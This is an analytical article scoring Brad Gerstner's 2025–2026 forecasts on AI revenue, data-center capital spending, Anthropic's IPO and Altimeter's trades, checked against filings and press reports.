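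The first half of that post was wrong. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. Its run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, did far exceed $13 billion. It rose from roughly $6 billion at the end of 2024, according to OpenAI's finance chief in Fortune (2026), to $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap*. The annual total was much lower than the final run-rate because revenue grew so fast during the year. If the run-rate climbed steadily, it averaged $13.7 billion over the year, close to what OpenAI actually took in. Altman probably meant the run-rate, which on the same straight line would have been about $19 billion on the day he spoke.

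The $100 billion part of Gerstner's prediction is still open. OpenAI had earlier expected to reach that level in 2029 (Fortune, 2025), so reaching it in 2028 would prove Gerstner right. Growth was strong for most of 2026 and then stopped. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put the run-rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below OpenAI's internal target. With smooth growth, the run-rate would have to double by the middle of 2027 to meet Altman's date, or by the middle of 2028 to meet Gerstner's.

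In September 2026, news outlets had widely reported a run-rate of $70 billion. Revenue didn't collapse after that. In October, Axios reported that the higher figure counted sales made through partners in full. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $30, the lab can report either $100 or $70. OpenAI also adds customers' projected usage to the money from current subscriptions when it calculates its run-rate (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

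### Anthropic pulls ahead

Gerstner said in June 2026 that one of the big questions going into the year had been whether AI revenue would "actually show up". Models that could work on long tasks without losing track changed his mind. He mentioned Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and said Altimeter saw the signal in January. Once revenue climbed, it was clear to him that customers were "voting with their wallets".

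Anthropic's run-rate went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Run-rates deserve suspicion because a company can calculate them by annualizing revenue from its best few weeks. A better check is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

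The filing supports the run-rates. If Anthropic earned a twelfth of $30 billion in April and a twelfth of $47 billion in each of May and June, its second-quarter revenue would have been about $10.3 billion. It reported $11.6 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, whose figures from the filing appear below. The OpenAI figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Sacra's *OpenAI*, and the third-quarter figure is an estimate based on the 50% quarterly growth that Landymore reported.

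| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Run-rate at the end of 2025 | $21.4 billion | $9 billion |
| Revenue, January–March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |

The gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, and nearly half its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. By the same method, OpenAI's run-rate in September was $70 billion, the figure given in early reports, while Sacra estimated Anthropic's run-rate at the end of October at $80 billion.

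Even so, the revenue had arrived, and Altimeter's estimate of $100 billion for 2026 looks about right or a little low. The two labs took in roughly $56 billion in the first nine months. If neither grew in the fourth quarter, they would end the year with about $83 billion, before counting what Microsoft, Google and others earned from AI. The estimate can't be scored exactly because Gerstner didn't say whether he was adding the labs' sales to those of the cloud companies, which would count some of the same dollars twice.

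He hadn't expected so much of it to come from Anthropic. In January 2025 he had wondered whether the company could afford to keep up. In October 2025 he said OpenAI's deals would make it "very, very difficult" for anyone but Google, Meta and Amazon to compete on computing scale. Two quarters later Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, partly with computing it rented from others, including Elon Musk's SpaceX. By then Gerstner had invested in Anthropic. Altimeter and three other firms led its $65 billion funding round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In November, Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion.

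Anthropic's accounts also bear on Gurley's question about real demand. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so it wasn't relying on investors to cover its running costs. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge for notes that convert into shares, and its operating loss was $693 million. But the revenue had weak spots, since five customers supplied about a quarter of it and Anthropic estimated that 5–7% came from customers it later found breaking its rules.

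### Cheap tokens, expensive tokens

Fast growth at two labs was also relevant to the older argument about commoditization. In June 2026 Gerstner recalled that the consensus on BG2, at least in his debates with Gurley, had been that open-weight models were catching up and that people wouldn't pay extra for the best models. He said the evidence now suggested otherwise, with frontier models taking 90% of revenue. He gave no source for the figure, but investor Gavin Baker, a guest on the show, thought the share was probably higher.

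In early 2024 Gerstner feared that free models would drive prices to zero, and he thought a $20 subscription to an assistant was indefensible. He now called those views mistaken. But his main forecast of commoditization was about models behind the frontier, and it fits a market where the leaders take nearly all the money.

Baker replied that open-weight models could carry most of the world's tokens and still earn very little. In his example, they had 80% of the tokens while frontier models kept 90% of the value, which would mean each frontier token earned 36 times as much as an open-weight one. That is plausible if companies send routine work to cheap models and save the best ones for jobs like coding, where mistakes are expensive. "You don't need Albert Einstein to book a trip," Baker said. Tang cited an Altimeter survey of 300 companies, in which even those already routing work to cheaper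 models expected to use more frontier tokens.

The 90% figure may not last. Gerstner relayed Huang's view that open-weight models would capture a significant part of the revenue as soon as they could handle long tasks. Without endorsing or rejecting that view, he asked his guests whether the frontier labs would by then have achieved something else that kept the revenue with them. A large share for the frontier labs as a group also doesn't protect any one of them. Forlini reported that OpenAI's growth stalled in the fall partly because customers disliked its newest model, while one of Google's was gaining users. Frontier models may be fairly easy to swap for one another, even if they are expensive compared with open-weight ones.

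Gurley went further in a CNBC interview on 16 March 2026 than he had on the podcast. He said that "one day we're going to have an AI reset", because quick fortunes attract imitators and waves of them create bubbles. He expected AI companies to "trip and run out of money", and advised investors to buy battered software shares afterward. According to *Benchmark's Bill Gurley* (Rogelberg, 2026), he recalled that Uber's losses of $2 billion a year had given him "high anxiety" when he was on its board, and called the way OpenAI and Anthropic operated "a scary way to run a company". At the time, Anthropic had spent more than $10 billion training models that had earned it about half as much.

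He set no date, so the warning is too vague to score. Anthropic soon became a poor example of it, though OpenAI remained a better one. According to Forlini, OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It also had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. On 4 December, the day after a difficult Senate hearing for Huang, news of OpenAI's stalled revenue helped push Nvidia's shares down 8% and CoreWeave's down 12%.

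## Forecasts from June to December 2026, most of them still open

By June 2026, AI was clearly producing revenue, and Gerstner wanted to know whether that revenue could grow fast enough to pay for the next round of data centers. Two days before SpaceX went public, he discussed the question on BG2 with Gavin Baker and Andrew Fox of the investment firm Atreides Management and Altimeter's Clark Tang. Morgan Stanley had just raised its forecast for 2027 capital spending from $950 billion to $1.1 trillion. Gerstner suspected the total would be closer to $1.5 trillion, partly because the bank had left out companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave.

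He then said such spending would be reasonable if revenue reached $200 billion by the end of 2026, perhaps $400–500 billion the next year, and more than $1 trillion by 2029. Because this was conditional, it is closer to a scenario than a forecast. A moment earlier, someone had said more firmly that 2026 would end "well over" $200 billion. The Transcript Desk attributes that statement to Baker, but its speaker labels look scrambled there, with the same question about margins appearing under two names. CEOInterviews.AI credits Baker with the $1.5 trillion figure, but that figure and the revenue path through 2029 are probably Gerstner's, since in September he repeated the figure and gave a similar revenue path.

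The $200 billion figure makes sense only as a run-rate, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's actual 2026 revenue will be far below it. The capex forecast can't be checked until early 2028.

Gerstner also said he believed the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "may be over in the next two to three years", as AI systems began to help improve their successors. He said this while arguing that frontier labs should focus on their models and think twice about side projects such as designing chips. He didn't say what would count as the end of the race, so the forecast will be too vague to score even in 2029.

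His view of SpaceX is easier to check. Banks expected the company's revenue to grow from about $18 billion in 2025 to $160 billion in 2028, helped by a new business renting computing to Anthropic and Google. Gerstner called the forecasts for the satellite and data center businesses "totally doable". Altimeter already owned SpaceX shares and expected to buy more in the offering.

### Can $300 billion pay for $1.5 trillion?

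Gerstner asked his guests whether the AI labs' projected 2027 revenue of about $300 billion was enough to support capex of $1.5 trillion.

The group responded by estimating gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. One speaker suggested 50% and another 60% or 70%. Those margins give an annual gross profit of $150–210 billion, which would take seven to ten years to add up to $1.5 trillion. Tang said that perhaps 35% of the spending was for training future models and wasn't yet meant to earn anything. Excluding that share leaves $975 billion, which the same profits would cover in about four and a half to six and a half years.

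But gross margin is the wrong measure here, because a lab rents much of its computing, and the rent it subtracts to calculate gross profit is the data center owner's income. If the lab's margin rises because it pays less rent, the owner has less money to recover the cost of the building. It is simpler to treat the labs and the owners as one business that receives $300 billion from customers and must cover all the costs.

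The largest cost missing from the discussion was depreciation, the yearly loss in value as equipment wears out or becomes outdated. The Atreides guests said a gigawatt of data center cost about $60 billion, of which $35 billion was for chips and $25 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling. At that price, $1.5 trillion buys 25 gigawatts. Suppose the chips last five years and everything else lasts 20:

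- Chips: $875 billion ÷ 5 = $175 billion a year
- Everything else: $625 billion ÷ 20 = about $31 billion a year

If the companies borrowed half the money at 7%, they would also owe about $52 billion a year in interest. Together these costs come to almost $260 billion, leaving about $40 billion for electricity, staff and research, before counting depreciation on the data centers built in 2025 and 2026. Using chips for training doesn't reduce these costs, because those chips wear out too, and the labs will presumably have to keep training new models.

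This doesn't prove a bust, because much of the capex also supports older businesses, such as advertising and ordinary cloud computing, and a data center finished late in 2027 will earn most of its money in later years. Revenue of $450 billion, in the middle of Gerstner's range for 2027, would leave about $190 billion. The $300 billion alone can't justify the spending, which can pay off only if revenue keeps growing quickly after the money has gone out.

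Tang thought revenue would do that. He said the best deals had brought in about $20 billion a year per gigawatt at the start of 2026 and were now bringing in $30 billion or more. At $30 billion, 25 gigawatts would earn $750 billion a year. But all the new capacity, including the part Tang had just set aside for training, would have to earn as much per gigawatt as the best deals.

A study reported in International Business Times' *The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (2026) was much gloomier. It estimated that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn an adequate return, but forecast only $3.6 trillion. Gerstner's path doesn't close that gap. If AI revenue were $100 billion in 2026 and then followed his path to $1 trillion in 2029, it would total about $2.2 trillion by the end of 2029. The comparison is loose because the owners have other customers,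 but it shows how much of the needed revenue would have to come at the end of the decade.

By September, Gerstner had a construction forecast that fitted his capex figure. 许 reported that Gerstner expected the world to add about 25 gigawatts of computing in 2027, limited by slow permits, queues for grid connections, and shortages of equipment and skilled workers. He expected about half of it to go to Anthropic and OpenAI. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected 43 gigawatts, which would cost about $2.6 trillion at the Atreides price. Gerstner's forecast is one of his better ones because it has a date and a number and differs from a well-informed rival's.

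### The $180 billion condition

Gerstner gave that forecast at the All-In Summit, where he also set a revenue test for the AI boom. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had combined run-rate revenue of about $100 billion, which had to reach at least $180 billion by the end of the year for the "AI trade" to make sense. It would then have to reach $450 billion, $800 billion and eventually almost $1 trillion to keep up with capital spending. He said the cloud companies couldn't keep building at this pace without enough tenants for their data centers.

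The starting figure was about right. Third-quarter revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, excluding SpaceX, works out to $108 billion a year. How close the latest run-rates come to $180 billion depends on how revenue is counted. The table uses Sacra's October estimate for Anthropic and the November figure for OpenAI.

| Run-rate in billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
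| As reported | 80 | 50 | Not counted | 130 |
| Counting both labs' partner sales in full | 80 | 70 | Not counted | 150 |
| As reported, plus all of SpaceX | 80 | 50 | About 47 | About 177 |

The SpaceX figure is a rough estimate from June that combines its 2025 revenue of $18 billion with the $29 billion a year its new computing deals were said to be worth. The total in the last row is almost enough, but it shouldn't count because it includes rockets and satellite internet. It also counts some money twice, since Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing out of its own revenue. Gerstner can't have been counting all of SpaceX in September either, since the two labs alone accounted for his $100 billion.

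On the reported figures, the three companies were about $50 billion short, less any SpaceX AI revenue that is not double-counted. Anthropic's run-rate had risen by about $33 billion in the five months to the end of October, while OpenAI's had stopped growing. The condition remains open until 31 December, but the companies will probably not meet it.

In the talk, Gerstner called the labs' monthly figure the most important number in the market and said he might take more risk if it stayed at $8 billion instead of falling to $4 billion. 许 describes these amounts as monthly revenue, but they look more like monthly increases in run-rate. The same series gives Anthropic $11 billion for March, and in The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, Baker described $11 billion as the annual revenue Anthropic had added in a single month. If $8 billion was the labs'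 combined increase, even three and a half months at that pace would have brought the total to only $128 billion, below Gerstner's target.

### Four percent of what?

Gerstner was less worried about the size of the market. He said AI companies needed to capture only about 4% of it, or $1.2 trillion, to absorb the capex under way, which implies a market of $30 trillion a year. According to 许, he included knowledge workers, advertising, software and business workflows in that market, while 华尔街见闻's *两年前所有人都笑老黄，现在AI“10亿倍增长”真的来了* (roughly, "Two years ago everyone laughed at Huang; now AI's billionfold growth is really here") mentions only white-collar work. The difference matters little, because advertising and software are worth a few trillion dollars at most, so nearly all of the $30 trillion has to be people's pay.

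As an estimate of pay, $30 trillion isn't absurd. It is more than a quarter of the world's output, and Huang had valued human thinking at $50 trillion. The argument is weaker where it treats 4% of pay as 4% of the work. Companies replace workers with AI because it costs less, so each dollar of AI revenue has to displace more than a dollar of wages. If AI did a job for a fifth of the cost, $1.2 trillion in revenue would replace $6 trillion of work, or 20% of the $30 trillion. AI could also earn the money by helping people produce more, but then its customers would need to find buyers for the extra output.

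Gerstner's best evidence was that companies had begun to grow without hiring. Uber expected revenue to rise about 20% and Snowflake about 30%, both with no increase in headcount. He thought that with AI, profit margins at Nasdaq companies would rise by more than one percentage point a year, up from 0.38. But any savings the companies keep as profit can't also be revenue for Anthropic or OpenAI.

A large market doesn't show how soon customers will pay, either. The two labs' combined run-rate would have to grow about ninefold to reach $1.2 trillion.

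### "Google 2005"

On 16 November, three days before Anthropic was due to start trading, Gerstner told CNBC, "This is Google 2005." He said there had once been 20 search engines, and by 2004 "there is one left standing that captured 99% of all the upside". He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were similarly pulling away from their rivals and "will capture the lion's share of the economic value". He also said, "We're major shareholders in both" (Lange, 2026, *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment*).

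The most obvious problem with the comparison is Google. Lange put its quarterly cloud revenue at $31 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and Gemini's users at one billion, up from 750 million early in the year. That revenue was more than Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined. The figures show that Google isn't being left behind like the search engines of 2004, but they don't prove that its models are winning, because its cloud business also includes ordinary computing and office software and earns some of its money from Anthropic.

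Search also favored a single winner in a way that AI models may not. As more people used Google, it could sell more advertising and learn more from their clicks, and nobody had much reason to use two search engines. Companies already split their work between AI models, which makes it easier for several suppliers to survive. Gerstner's own version has two winners, and OpenAI's revenue stalled that fall, which showed how quickly one of them could lose ground.

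The comparison can't apply to the size of the gains. Google was worth about $23 billion when it listed in 2004, and its value has since risen more than a hundredfold. A similar rise from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth more than the world produces in a year. Gerstner's claim about who will take most of the value is still open, but he gave no share or date. *Silicon-Valley-Investor Gerstner* (2026) reported that he expected Anthropic to be one of the stock market's big winners over the next decade.

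### What Altimeter bought and sold

Much of what is known about Altimeter's trades comes from Form 13F, a quarterly list of shares that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings support the view that Gerstner had become less optimistic about Google. Altimeter sold all 519,290 of its Alphabet shares in the first three months of 2026 and bought $259.5 million of shares in the chip designer Arm, according to *Billionaire Brad Gerstner Dumped All of His Alphabet* (South, 2026).

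On 4 May, Gerstner said Nvidia would be the first company worth $10 trillion, according to Podcast Digest's *CNBC Scott Wapner with Brad Gerstner at Milken Global* (2026). He said that by 16 November he had cut his position from large to small. Altimeter's 13F, filed that day, still listed Nvidia as its largest disclosed holding because it showed positions as of 30 September. Beren (2026) reported in *Billionaire Brad Gerstner's Altimeter Opened a $680 Million Tesla Stake* that in the quarter ending 30 September the firm had also sold its Qualcomm and Applied Materials shares and bought a put on a fund of chip shares, an option that gains value when the fund's price falls.

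Nvidia's shares closed at $156.37 on 16 November, down 29% in a month, so the timing of Altimeter's sale matters. Lange linked that day's 4% fall to Huang's reported resignation as chief executive, and Gerstner spoke of Huang being "pushed out". Nvidia's business was still growing fast, with revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July and a forecast of $108 billion for the next. Altimeter avoided most of the fall in the share price if it sold in early October, but not if it sold in November. The filing for the end of December will show how many shares it had left, but not when it sold the others.

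At that price Nvidia was worth about $3.8 trillion, so its value would have to grow more than two and a half times to reach $10 trillion. The forecast is open because Gerstner gave no deadline and no other company has reached that value first. His warning in June has held up better. He said that the moment investors got nervous about AI revenue, "the entire semiconductor complex is going to take a massive hit". Nvidia's drop on 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, fits that warning.

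His overall exposure is harder to follow. In June he said Altimeter had gone from "large" exposure to "medium-small" because prices had risen and he was worried about inflation and geopolitics, though an automatic transcription has "normal" instead of "medium-small". On 24 September he told CNBC that the firm had moved from large to medium because ten-year government bond yields were above 5% (Moadel, 2026, *Meta's Loudest AI Bull Just Cut His Own Stock Exposure*). Either he had added risk over the summer and cut it again, or he was describing much the same position twice. In the September interview he also called Meta's Muse agent the company's next "10x moment". Altimeter held $763.3 million of Meta shares at the end of June.

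A 13F doesn't show a firm's overall exposure. The $9.8 billion of shares in Altimeter's September filing is only part of the firm's money, because the form leaves out cash, short positions, most foreign holdings and stakes in private companies, which for Altimeter included OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of September. The form also lists a put without its cost, strike price or expiry date, so an outsider can't tell whether Altimeter had bought cheap insurance or made a large bet against chips.

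Gerstner wanted to add Anthropic shares. He said Altimeter was "putting in for $5 billion" of the company's share sale, more than five times Altimeter's largest previous order in a public offering. 财联社's *超级IPO，遭疯抢* (2026) (roughly, "A super-IPO in a buying frenzy") quoted him as saying that AI was entering a period led by models and applications, after three and a half years led by infrastructure. This was a real change for an investor who had reportedly kept 80% of his capital in chips, and it fits his sale of Nvidia. The order is harder to reconcile with his September test, because the labs were still far short of the revenue he had said the AI trade needed.

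Altimeter might not have received all the shares it ordered. Gerstner said investors had asked for 10 to 20 times as many shares as were on offer. If the banks had scaled everyone back equally, Altimeter would have received between $250 million and $500 million worth. Investors often ask for more than they expect to get because they know orders can be scaled back. Altimeter already owned Anthropic shares from the May funding round, so it stood to gain from a successful listing however few new shares it received.

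The listing succeeded, at least in raising money. Anthropic first offered its shares at $70–78 each, aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, below the $2 trillion mentioned a few months earlier. It raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). That valuation is about 55% above the one in May, but Altimeter's gain per share was probably smaller because Anthropic issued new shares.

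Professional investors still disagreed about what the company was worth. Before trading began, New Street Research set a price target of $105 a share, at least a third above the initial range. Ashley MacNeill of the investment firm Vista Equity Partners was more skeptical, and mocked a company that was selling itself on curing cancer but "can't figure out how to price its IPO" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Wall Street still can’t price AI*).
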